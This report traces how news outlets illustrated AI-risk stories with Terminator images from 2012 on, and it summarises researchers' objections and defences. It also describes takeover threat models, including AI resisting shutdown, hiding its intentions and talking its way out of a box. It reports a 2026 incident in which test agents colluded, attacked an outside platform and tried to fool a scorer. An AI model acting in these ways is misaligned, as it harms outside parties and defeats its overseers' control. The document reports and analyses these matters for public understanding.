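# Terminator imagery in media coverage of AI risk, and researchers' objections to it

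## How stories about AI risk came to carry Terminator pictures

News outlets have often illustrated stories about the dangers of artificial intelligence with the red-eyed metal skeleton of the *Terminator* films. This report uses "Terminator picture" to mean a still from those films, or an image of a similar skeleton or an armed humanoid robot, that accompanies a story about AI. Many AI researchers object to these pictures, some because they think the pictures misrepresent a serious danger and others because they think the pictures exaggerate a minor one. A few writers defend the comparison. The record is most complete for 2012 to 2017, when the idea that AI might threaten human survival first reached the general press.

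### The films and the concern

In *The Terminator* (1984), directed by James Cameron, a military AI called Skynet has started a nuclear war and is hunting down the survivors. Facing defeat by a human resistance in 2029, it sends an android back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, whose son will lead that resistance. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays the android, which has a metal skeleton under living flesh. Near the end, a fire burns the flesh away and the bare skeleton keeps pursuing her. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet sends a shape-shifting android of liquid metal after the son, and the resistance sends a reprogrammed android of the older type to protect him. The second film also explains that the war begins when Skynet becomes self-aware, its frightened operators try to shut it down, and it fires missiles at Russia to provoke a counterstrike. The familiar press picture shows the android,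 which is a weapon of Skynet, the system that decides to destroy humanity.

Safety researchers worry about a very capable system with misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what its makers or users want. The standard example comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Superintelligence is his term for an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), he imagined such a machine with the single aim of maximising the number of paperclips. Without any malice, it might eliminate people because they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and it might use the atoms in their bodies as raw material. The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an AI the same reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources. *Taking Superintelligence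 Seriously*, Brundage's review of the book, lists further sub-goals of this kind, including keeping one's goals unchanged and improving one's own thinking. Bostrom calls this danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

### The "Terminator centre" of November 2012

In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University. They meant to study threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. The opening of the university's announcement of the centre, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, is about the mathematician I. J. Good and does not mention killer androids. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965 and later advised Stanley Kubrick on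 *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Reporters covering Cambridge University's planned centre for the study of existential risk brought in the Terminator within a day or so. The Associated Press was an exception. Its article, Hui (2012), *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, used the computer HAL from Kubrick's film as the comparison and quoted Price on "machines that are not malicious" but whose interests leave people out. In New Zealand on the same day, 25 November, Satherley (2012), *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*, began with the nuclear holocaust and cyborg armies of 2029 and asked whether they could become real. On 26 November, The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) described the subject as robots taking over the world "Terminator style". Its picture is credited to a Getty photographer, but the credit doesn't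 identify the subject, so it can't be counted as a Terminator picture. On 27 November, SiliconANGLE published *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012), and India's Millennium Post published *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012), which relied on the Daily Mail.

The best-documented pictures are in Fox News' *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University* (2015), a story taken from The Sun. Despite that date, Fox's web version reports the 2012 announcement as news. It has two images, both credited to Orion Pictures, the company that released the first film. Beneath them, Price explains that the worry is about yielding control to intelligences that are "simply indifferent to us". Readers therefore got the film's account of the danger from the headline and pictures, and a quite different one from Price, whose work the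 story was about.

Silicon UK's *Cambridge Centre To Study Prospect Of Robot Apocalypse* reports that Price acknowledged the idea's resemblance to *Battlestar Galactica* and *Terminator*, and argued that this was a reason to investigate it. He preferred the example of gorillas. He told reporters that they are going extinct, although people are not "actively hostile towards them", because people control the environment in ways that suit themselves. ITPro printed this remark under the headline *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines*, which contains the subtitle of the third Terminator film.

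Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, collected headlines from the stories on the university's blog Practical Ethics, among them "'Terminator' risk to be investigated by scientists" and "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk". He wrote that the stories were "invariably illustrated with red-eyed robot heads" and blamed the pictures for making the subject look silly.

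The LessWrong forum thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012) began with a selection of 16 press stories and the remark that they held "a lot of Terminator II photos". A commenter counted 8 stories with a picture from the film series and 11 that mentioned *Terminator* in the text. Only one, in New Scientist, had neither a Terminator picture nor a reference to HAL or Schwarzenegger. Some stories had only the picture and others only the mention, so between 12 and 15 of the 16 brought in *Terminator*. Another commenter reported that NPR's morning programme had played a clip of the android's line "Hasta la vista, baby".

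The commenter's figure of half is well below Sandberg's "invariably". Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since the commenter counted pictures from the films and Sandberg's phrase would include any red-eyed robot. But the tally is weak evidence about coverage in general, because the person who started the thread chose the stories, at a time when Google News listed 119 sources, and had evidently already noticed the photographs. Even if the 16 stories had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

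The centre's founders had wanted publicity. A project manager at Bostrom's institute, who gave his name in the thread as Sean, said the coverage came from a deliberate "media splash" and thought it useful that the term "existential risk" was reaching the public at all. He was less happy with the Sunday Times coverage and attributed its more controversial statements to the journalist.

### Coverage of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

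Bostrom's book gave editors a more demanding subject, but many readers still came to it through the film. A post on the community weblog MetaFilter, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), introduced the book as a set of detailed arguments "in support of your fears of Skynet", the film's AI and the part of it closest to Bostrom's subject. In an interview for his publisher's blog the same month, Bostrom was asked whether a superintelligence would be like *Terminator*. He answered that stories suffer from a "good-story bias" because they need humanlike heroes, mounting difficulties and an enemy with a fatal flaw, and that the scenarios that meet those needs may overlap very little with the probable ones. He thought it far more likely that nothing unusual would happen until everyone was suddenly dead. He added that his concern was not about robotics in particular, since the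 danger lay in the machine's mind rather than its body.

By early 2015 Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all voiced similar fears, and media coverage had grown as a result. *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising*, a May 2015 interview in The Register, says that references to *The Terminator* and Isaac Asimov "abounded" in the reporting of those months. The interview repeats the pattern of 2012. Its headline is about a robot uprising, but the article explains the paperclip example accurately and reports Bostrom's view that extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are both possible.

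Headlines of the period tended to mention robots even when the arguments they covered did not. Business Insider gave seven reasons why Musk was wrong to think that "Intelligent Robots Will One Day Kill Us All", and The Telegraph told readers that the threat was "not just Hollywood fantasy". Brundage complained in his review that mischaracterisations of Bostrom "abound in the media". He meant articles that cited the limits of present AI as though they refuted a claim about machines decades away, and he did not mention pictures.

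Some of the coverage left the film out or used it with care. Another review of *Superintelligence*, in PopMatters, observed that films such as *Terminator* imagine the threat "on a human level", and suggested HAL as the closest screen equivalent to what Bostrom had in mind. The New Yorker's long profile of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), carried a drawing by Todd St. John. In it, Bostrom says that his wife "teases me about the Terminator and the robot army". Both this remark and his 2014 answer are about the films, and neither is a complaint about the pictures newspapers chose.

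### The two open letters of 2015

The clearest dispute over the coverage arose from an open letter that hardly mentions danger. On 2 January 2015, about 70 researchers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a three-day conference on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the conference and kept reporters away so that people could talk freely. On 11 January it published the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

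The signatories first described recent progress in AI. Research on intelligent agents, meaning systems that perceive and act in some environment, had produced successes in speech recognition, image classification, driverless cars and translation, and each improvement was now worth enough money to attract further investment. They wrote that the benefits could be huge, that the end of disease and poverty was "not unfathomable", and that it was therefore important to learn how to reap these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended expanded research into making AI robust and beneficial, and many reporters quoted their statement of the aim: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document set out research topics in economics, law, philosophy, computer security and AI itself. The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "robot".

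People who disagreed sharply about the long-term danger were all able to sign this. The signatories included Bostrom, Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued early on that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They also included Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who dismissed fear of machine intelligence as a "Frankenstein complex".

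On 12 January, CNET published Nick Statt's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015). Statt opened by saying that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was still decades away. BBC News ran the headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. Within days, the technology journalist Erik Sofge attacked both headlines in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He accused reporters of reading a document online, interviewing none of the people behind it, padding the story with old quotations from Musk and Hawking, and adding a headline that "conjures visions of skeletal androids stomping human skulls underfoot". He called the BBC's headline a falsehood and told his readers that journalists were lying to them.

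Sofge interviewed two people involved, which he had accused the others of not doing. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, said it was partly meant to calm the press, which "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence, and AI taking over". He said a person could worry about that, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". He was concerned with nearer problems, such as a mortgage lender's software breaking privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost exclusively on superintelligence. The institute had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people".

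Sofge was right to object to the BBC's headline about reining in research, since the signatories had asked for more of it. The BBC's first sentence, that they had pledged to ensure that the research benefits mankind, was fair. Sofge's larger charge, that journalists were lying when they presented the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines, is harder to defend. He acknowledged that some AI researchers, a small minority by his account, were extremely concerned about superintelligence, and that the research document attached to the letter had a section on their fears. Selman's stated worry about systems that reach a high-level goal in an unforeseen way is a mild form of the worry about misaligned goals. Soon after publication, Musk gave FLI $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial, with talk of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Sofge added a note conceding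 that he had underplayed the institute's interest in the matter.

The skeletal androids in this episode seem to have appeared mostly in the text rather than the pictures. The only caption in the BBC's story is for a video of Hawking. An AFP report, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), appeared on the science site Phys.org with a photograph of Roboy, an unarmed humanoid robot from the University of Zurich, at a trade fair. ITPro ran the sober headline *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, but in the subheading Musk warns researchers "to make society-friendly robots". Even these calmer reports included robots, though the letter did not. FLI still used the publicity. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), the institute's own notice, lists the BBC, CNET and Popular Science as sample coverage.

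FLI published a second open letter in July 2015, and because Hawking, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed both, the two are easy to confuse. The July letter was about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Its signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, whereas the January letter had not proposed any ban. A still from *The Terminator* suits the July letter better, because the film's android is an autonomous weapon that finds and shoots its victims without a person giving the order. But the signatories' own example was an armed quadcopter, a small drone that could be built soon and would look nothing like the android.

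### How common the pictures were

LeCun made the most quoted statement about how often the press used Terminator pictures. In 2017 he told The Verge that it had once been impossible to see a press article on AI without one. "It was always Terminator, 100 percent," he said, as The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* reported. He thought the pictures had become less common by then, and was glad. His objections prompted some editors to use the imagery. When LeCun said on another occasion that society's checks and balances would prevent AI from harming humanity, Gizmodo illustrated the story with an animated clip from *Terminator 2*, which the caption called a documentary.

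LeCun's figure of 100 percent is wrong, and he was plainly exaggerating for effect. The LessWrong tally found the picture on half of a set of stories that was, if anything, likely to include it more often than usual, and the BBC and The New Yorker both covered the subject in 2015 with other images. But LeCun's remark does show how the coverage felt to a prominent researcher who often spoke to the press. Sandberg, who was far more worried about AI than LeCun, had used the word "invariably" five years earlier, which suggests that the feeling did not depend on one's view of the risk.

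A much larger study is indirectly relevant. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. They selected over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to rate each one for relevance, optimism or pessimism about AI, and particular hopes and fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout the period, by roughly two or three to one. Coverage of both kinds rose steeply after 2009.

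Fear of losing control of AI was among the concerns that grew. As a share of articles on AI, it more than tripled from its 1980s level, and "doomsday" was among the keywords most associated with AI from 2010 to 2015. But the workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention even if only one of three workers had marked it. When they checked that rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs did not express it. The category's definition, "Humans lose control of powerful AI systems, e.g., Skynet", is itself a small piece of evidence of the film's reach.

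Fast and Horvitz's study makes LeCun's remark implausible for AI coverage as a whole, though it doesn't contradict him directly, because they studied the text of articles and he was talking about pictures. A cheerful article can carry a grim photograph, as Gizmodo's treatment of LeCun's own reassurances shows. But loss of control was a minor theme in the New York Times even at its height, so putting Terminator pictures on every such story would still have left most articles about AI without one. For the remark to hold, editors would also have had to routinely use Terminator pictures on stories about medical diagnosis and driverless cars. His complaint fits the popular press's stories about AI risk from around 2012 to 2015 far better.

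The AI risk stories that reached the most people came later. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. That May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 134,000 people have signed FLI's 2025 statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Fast and Horvitz's data end in 2016 and LeCun spoke in 2017, so his impression that the pictures were on the way out doesn't tell us how editors illustrated these later stories.

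## What researchers say the picture gets wrong, and the case for the comparison

Researchers have objected to Terminator pictures for two opposite reasons. Some fear superintelligence and think the pictures show the wrong danger, while others have thought there was hardly any danger to show. Writers who defend the comparison mostly respond to the first group. They defend comparing AI to Skynet, the AI that starts the war, rather than to the android in the photographs.

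A reader who took such a picture literally would conclude that the danger comes from a conscious robot that hates people, and that people with enough guns might beat it. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* calls the robot, the hatred and the consciousness "three separate misconceptions". It says the typical article shows an "evil-looking robot carrying a weapon", and jokes that such articles are rather impressive because they sum up the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, objected to the idea that people could win such a fight.

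### The robot body

According to the Future of Life Institute, a superintelligence with misaligned goals would need "no robotic body, merely an internet connection". It might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders or develop weapons that people cannot understand. Even if nobody could build robots, it could pay people to do its physical work without their realising what they were helping.

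In *Domination*, the lawyer and typographer Matthew Butterick adds the economic argument that an AI at war with humanity would have no reason to build mechanical soldiers when simpler methods need fewer resources. Films show such soldiers because they look good on screen. He calls the assumption that an AI would build them the "Skynet fallacy". The name doesn't quite fit, because Skynet in the films starts the war as software, using nuclear missiles that people have already built and connected to it. The objection about robot bodies is therefore a strong reason not to use a photograph of a metal skeleton, but it hardly applies to the films' story of how the war starts.

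A body can still make an AI more dangerous. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's recent Claude models in six everyday scenarios. When the researchers described the situations in text, the models nearly always behaved safely. When the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to bring out failures, so that rate doesn't predict how often this would happen in a real kitchen. But an editor could fairly cite the result to defend showing a robot. The result doesn't support the rest of the picture, because the model brought the knife out of confusion, not because it was hunting someone as the film's android does.

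### Malice and consciousness

Stephen Hawking's answers to questions from Reddit users appeared in October 2015. A teacher of AI had asked him about "The Terminator Conversation", the teacher's name for a discussion that came up in every class. The teacher usually told students that the media exaggerated the danger and that software has no evil intentions. In his reply, reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented what people said, but not that the danger was small. He wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". A person in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, the ants drown. The Future of Life Institute's myths page uses the same example.

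The anthill shows that an AI could do harm without hatred, but it doesn't explain why a highly intelligent machine would have goals that bad for us. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addressed that question in a 2018 conversation with the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, which MIRI transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He defended the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal. He asked listeners to imagine a visitor who offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would get very good at making paperclips. They would also keep growing food, doing research and defending themselves, because they would need all of that to go on making paperclips. He argued that a machine that wanted paperclips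 for their own sake could be just as effective, without any defect in its intelligence.

According to the forum writer skluug, who defends the comparison with the film, he told Harris that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator "on every single article". He said nobody sane on his side of the argument thought computer chips would break the laws of physics and spontaneously start wanting to hurt people. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, made a similar complaint on its podcast The Weeds in March 2021. She thought films in which "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because people who had them in mind would find the whole subject ridiculous.

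The Future of Life Institute argues that consciousness is beside the point, since it makes no difference to a pedestrian whether the driverless car that hits them feels anything. A machine can have goals in the narrow sense that a heat-seeking missile does, without any inner experience. This objection fits the picture less well than the objection to malice, because a photograph of a metal skull can look hateful but can't really look conscious. It applies better to Skynet, which turns on its operators in *Terminator 2* just after becoming "self-aware". A generous viewer could take the phrase to mean only that Skynet has worked out that it is something its operators can switch off, which an AI would need to know for the argument about avoiding shutdown to apply.

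### A fight that people might win

Armstrong wrote in The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* (2014) that "Arnie's character lacks the one characteristic" people need to worry about, which is extreme intelligence. The android is strong, armoured and almost indestructible, but humans dominate chimpanzees because of their somewhat larger brains, not their strength. Humans built industry and reached a population of billions, while chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand and depend on human decisions about conservation. An AI that existed purely as software could copy itself, train the copies at high speed and have them work together. It could then gain power by predicting the stock market, hacking, or giving everybody such good advice that they came to depend on it.

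Armstrong also expected such an AI to hide its intentions while it was weak, because it could not achieve anything if people turned it off. There would then be no obvious moment for a war to begin. Bostrom made a similar point when he said that nothing unusual might happen until everyone was suddenly dead.

Harris raised the opposite intuition with Yudkowsky by citing the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who had said on Harris's podcast that he would unplug or shoot an AI that made too many paperclips. Tyson's answer would work against a fairly stupid android. Yudkowsky replied, in the conversation that MIRI transcribed, that Tyson should imagine himself in the box, with a less intelligent creature outside pointing the gun. In that position, Tyson would not start by shouting demands. Yudkowsky had once tested the idea on someone from a mailing list who was sure that he could keep an AI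 locked up. Yudkowsky played the AI over a text chat, promised the man $10 if he held out for a couple of hours, and persuaded him to open the box. One volunteer with $10 at stake is weak evidence about what a laboratory would do, but it shows that confidence like Tyson's can be misplaced.

This objection applies to Skynet as well as the android. Skynet has nuclear weapons, android factories and a time machine, yet in 2029 it is losing to a human resistance. But the objection depends on how capable the AI is, since people might well defeat one that was only about as clever as they are.

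### Researchers who thought the danger remote

For the release of *Terminator: Dark Fate*, BBC News interviewed researchers who had the opposite concern, that the film would make the public too frightened (*Why Terminator*, 2019). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, said the films didn't fit how people build AI systems "today and in the foreseeable future". He thought superintelligence was very far off and possibly unattainable. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook's AI laboratory said of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "that's not going to happen". Neil Lawrence, who had just left Amazon for Cambridge, preferred to call most AI "computers and statistics". Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath thought AI was already helping people to destroy their democracies and corrupt their economies.

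Bengio has since changed his mind about the danger. In 2023 he signed the call for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. His 2019 interview is good evidence of what a leading researcher thought then, but quoting it as his current opinion is a mistake.

Some of the claims about capability have aged just as badly. Bengio told the BBC that the best systems could not even control "the body of a mouse". Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reported a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. The firm gave each model five practice attempts at each of ten household and industrial tasks, let it keep only the notes and code it had written, and then scored it on ten new scenes per task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every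 time at playing the right melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, but no model finished an attempt with even one item of laundry in the washing machine.

Four months earlier, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, had used a simulation of the same robot, the Unitree G1. None of their models ever got it to stand up from a collapsed position. They concluded that language models could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that turns simple commands into coordinated movements. The two groups set different tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure four months of progress. Neither test included a mouse, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes real robots fail. Even so, Bengio's comparison no longer supports its intended point, that AI is nowhere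 near controlling a body.

The main premise of Grefenstette's argument no longer holds. He called AI with general, human-like abilities "an unrealistic prospect" because progress was concentrated in very specific skills. But the models in the humanoid test work out a chess move or a sum, then write the code that makes the robot's hands carry out the answer. Lawrence's description of AI as statistics may still be a fair account of how such models learn, but it doesn't imply a limit on what they can do.

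Claims that AI was weak in 2019 are about timing, so they don't bear on whether the android or Skynet is a good guide to what a powerful AI would do. Other worries in the BBC report have lasted better, including Bengio's about surveillance, inequality and warfare. Lawrence thought the film might get people thinking about future wars, and Bryson welcomed any attention to autonomous weapons, the one subject for which the android is a reasonable illustration. The BBC illustrated its report with two Terminator photographs and ended by asking readers whether they would have clicked without one.

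### The case for Skynet

Piper's remarks on The Weeds led to both of the main defences. Her interviewer, the journalist Matthew Yglesias, had played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether that sort of thing was "for real". In 2022 the pseudonymous writer skluug argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, that Piper should have said yes, apart from the time travel. People may one day create AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. According to skluug, those two possibilities make the film's story plausible and are also why people worry about real AI.

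Piper and Harris had both described the film as a story about machines that hate people, but skluug's post points out that Skynet doesn't hate them in the scripts. In the first film, a resistance fighter explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second, its operators panic and "try to pull the plug", and it fights back. Skynet attacks to survive, which skluug identifies as instrumental convergence. Critics who remember hatred may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine calls humanity a plague.

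Critics of the picture have predicted a similar motive. Tegmark records that Hawking, in the same Reddit session in which he dismissed malice, wrote that an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop "a drive to survive and acquire more resources" as a step towards its other goals. Armstrong's AI lies so that nobody will turn it off. The objection about malice is fair when applied to the image of a glowering metal face, but it is wrong about Skynet.

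Still, skluug's reading has a gap. Instrumental convergence requires a further goal that survival serves, and neither speech specifies Skynet's. An AI that was just afraid of dying would act the same way. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), Yglesias fills the gap by supposing that Skynet had instructions to eliminate threats and concluded that everyone was a threat. That would make the first film a story about a badly specified goal. This guess is sensible, but the fighter's speech doesn't mention any instructions. The second film comes closer to the standard argument because the operators really are about to shut Skynet down.

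Yglesias defends the films' account of the risk, which he writes has "nothing to do with Schwarzenegger" and comes from a nuclear launch that happens offscreen. He dismisses the BBC's point about AI's inability to control a body as a red herring, since a computer can obviously fire a missile. He suggests that a safety researcher asked at a party whether the work is "like the Terminator" should say "Basically!" and then explain that the worry is about Skynet, not androids with shotguns. He also thinks the films get the politics right. Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying one company's research, but rival armies will go on building such systems, so somebody has to work out how to make them safe.

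One of his arguments is poor. He proposes that worried AI researchers should embrace the films because complacent ones dislike them, but both groups could have good reasons of their own for disliking the comparison. His defence is also little help to a picture editor, because the photographs show the androids he wants to leave out. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner offers a milder defence that doesn't depend on the plot. He argues that history has so few examples of a technology threatening everybody that people, including experts, naturally turn to fiction.

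skluug accepts several objections. The time travel is absurd, although nobody who asks whether AI risk is like *Terminator* is asking about that. The war is too even, and Skynet never does anything very clever. To skluug this means that the real danger is "worse than Terminator", which is true if one expects superintelligence and doesn't help anyone who thinks the film exaggerates. The post also grants that some researchers expect quite different kinds of catastrophe from the sudden takeover in the film.

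For those other kinds, skluug turns to an article by Dylan Matthews of Vox headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." Matthews based it on *What failure looks like*, in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways things might go wrong. In the more violent one, AI systems come to seek influence, and society breaks down when people who rely on these systems find that the systems have failed. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people. In a comment that skluug quotes, Christiano wrote that this was a mistake and that he had meant influence over all kinds of resources, with control of the military as a central example. He added that this scenario "really is more like Terminator" than the article suggested. He thought Vox had done better with his other scenario, which was also the one that fitted the headline.

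According to skluug, Matthews also got the film wrong when he wrote that people built Skynet to slaughter other people. A commenter who appears to be Matthews admits under the post to not having seen *Terminator* "in a while". Christiano's comment doesn't justify the image of a metal skeleton, since an AI could control an army of drones, missiles or human soldiers. But it does make it hard to defend the claim that AI risk is nothing like *Terminator*, at least for people who take his second scenario seriously.

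### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent here is a language model that works through a long task by itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it into passing them. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, noted in his summary (Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

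The agents needed neither a robot body nor any hatred of people to do this, and the investigators could explain it from the agents' written reasoning without deciding whether the agents were conscious. On all three points, the incident fits the Future of Life Institute's account of the danger better than it fits the Terminator picture. It also gives some support to skluug, because the agents attacked an outside company as a means to an unrelated end.

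The resemblance to Skynet is only partial, though. Skynet fights for its own survival, whereas METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. People also stopped this attack when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Armstrong and Yudkowsky were writing about machines far more capable than these agents, so their claim that humans would lose such a fight remains untested.

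## Why the picture keeps being chosen and what it does to readers

Editors have kept using Terminator pictures despite researchers' objections. Anders Sandberg proposed a four-step loop to explain this in his 2012 Practical Ethics post, where he also collected headlines about the planned Cambridge centre.

Editors want stories that attract attention, and the contrast between a staid old university and the wild future threats it studies does that. It doesn't matter if readers find the threats silly, as long as the story isn't dull. Editors also need an image that everybody recognises, and for automation gone wrong that image is the Terminator, even if the researchers have clearly explained that they are worried about something else. Other outlets copy the story or comment on it, and each version distorts it a little more. People form their impression of the subject from these images, including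 journalists who will write later stories.

The 2012 coverage supports the step about copying, since Fox News and the Millennium Post both took their "Terminator" stories from British newspapers. Sandberg's claim that journalists learn from one another's pictures is plausible, but he gave no evidence for it, and testing it would require interviews with picture editors.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wrote on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva that people in the campaign against autonomous weapons had told her the label "killer robots" was mostly a way to engage the media. It seemed to have worked. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter attributed most of the science-fiction framing to the media and independent bloggers rather than to the campaigners.

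### What picture editors can choose from

Sandberg's loop is about what editors want, but they are also limited by what they can find, often in the last minutes before a deadline. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, Maggie Mustaklem, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, said that most journalists presumably rely on stock images. For AI, the stock libraries offer little besides blue brains, cyborgs and robots touching screens of blue code. She thought these pictures had hardly changed in decades, although the technology had changed completely. She added that newsrooms usually leave pictures to a separate department, so reporters seldom have a say in the final photograph. That would help explain how Huw Price's remarks about indifferent machines ended up beneath two pictures from the film.

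The market for stock images probably narrows the choice further. Many contributors are anonymous freelancers who earn a small fee for each licence, so they have good reason to imitate pictures that already sell and reuse their keywords. Search engines tend to keep popular pictures near the top, where editors find and license them, which makes them more popular still. Image generators don't easily solve the problem, because they learn from the same pictures. When the Reuters Institute interviewer asked ChatGPT for an image of recent developments in AI, it produced a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens.

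All this explains the use of glowing brains better than it explains the use of the red-eyed skeleton. Mustaklem's list includes nothing armed, and freelancers have no right to sell stills from a studio's film. An editor who wants the Terminator probably has to search for it deliberately, and Sandberg's point about images that everybody recognises better explains why an editor would.

Robots' share of the pictures fell in Germany, which would be surprising if the loop were very strong. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, examined 818 images from articles about AI in six national newspapers and magazines. It counted the objects in each image and compared 2019 with the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Robots fell from 16% of the objects to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%. People, usually those the article was about, made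 up nearly half in both periods. The later sample had 67 robots in 668 images, so at most about one picture in ten showed a robot.

An earlier automated analysis, summarised by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, found the opposite trend. Robots were the most common type of image in AI news and became more common between 2015 and 2019. The two studies covered different outlets as well as different years, so the trend may not have reversed everywhere. But the German researchers sensibly suggest that robot images declined because journalists had come to think of AI as a program people use every day. In the later period, the computer images most often showed computer chips and ChatGPT, which gave picture editors something real to photograph.

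The German count is limited evidence about Terminator pictures because it covers only the quality press and doesn't distinguish a menacing skeleton from a friendly household robot. Nearly all the robots that remained in the later sample were humanoid.

### Predictions about readers

Sandberg thought the pictures would lead people to dismiss the risk. His Practical Ethics post introduced the term "silliness heuristic" for dismissing a message because it looks silly, without weighing its content. A message can look silly because it sounds like nonsense, seems to have no practical use, would embarrass a listener who took it seriously, or is politically unacceptable. Anything associated with something silly also looks silly, so a picture alone can lead readers to dismiss the risk.

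Sandberg argued that if astronomers disagreed about whether an asteroid might hit the Earth, most people would happily pay for research to settle the question, but hardly anyone would pay for research into the risk of demon summoning. Experts disagree about AI risk too, so he thought people should treat it like the asteroid. He feared that the robot pictures helped to make it seem more like demon summoning, a matter for "boffins pondering terminators". He didn't expect politicians or funders to be immune, since education and status are little protection against this kind of mental shortcut.

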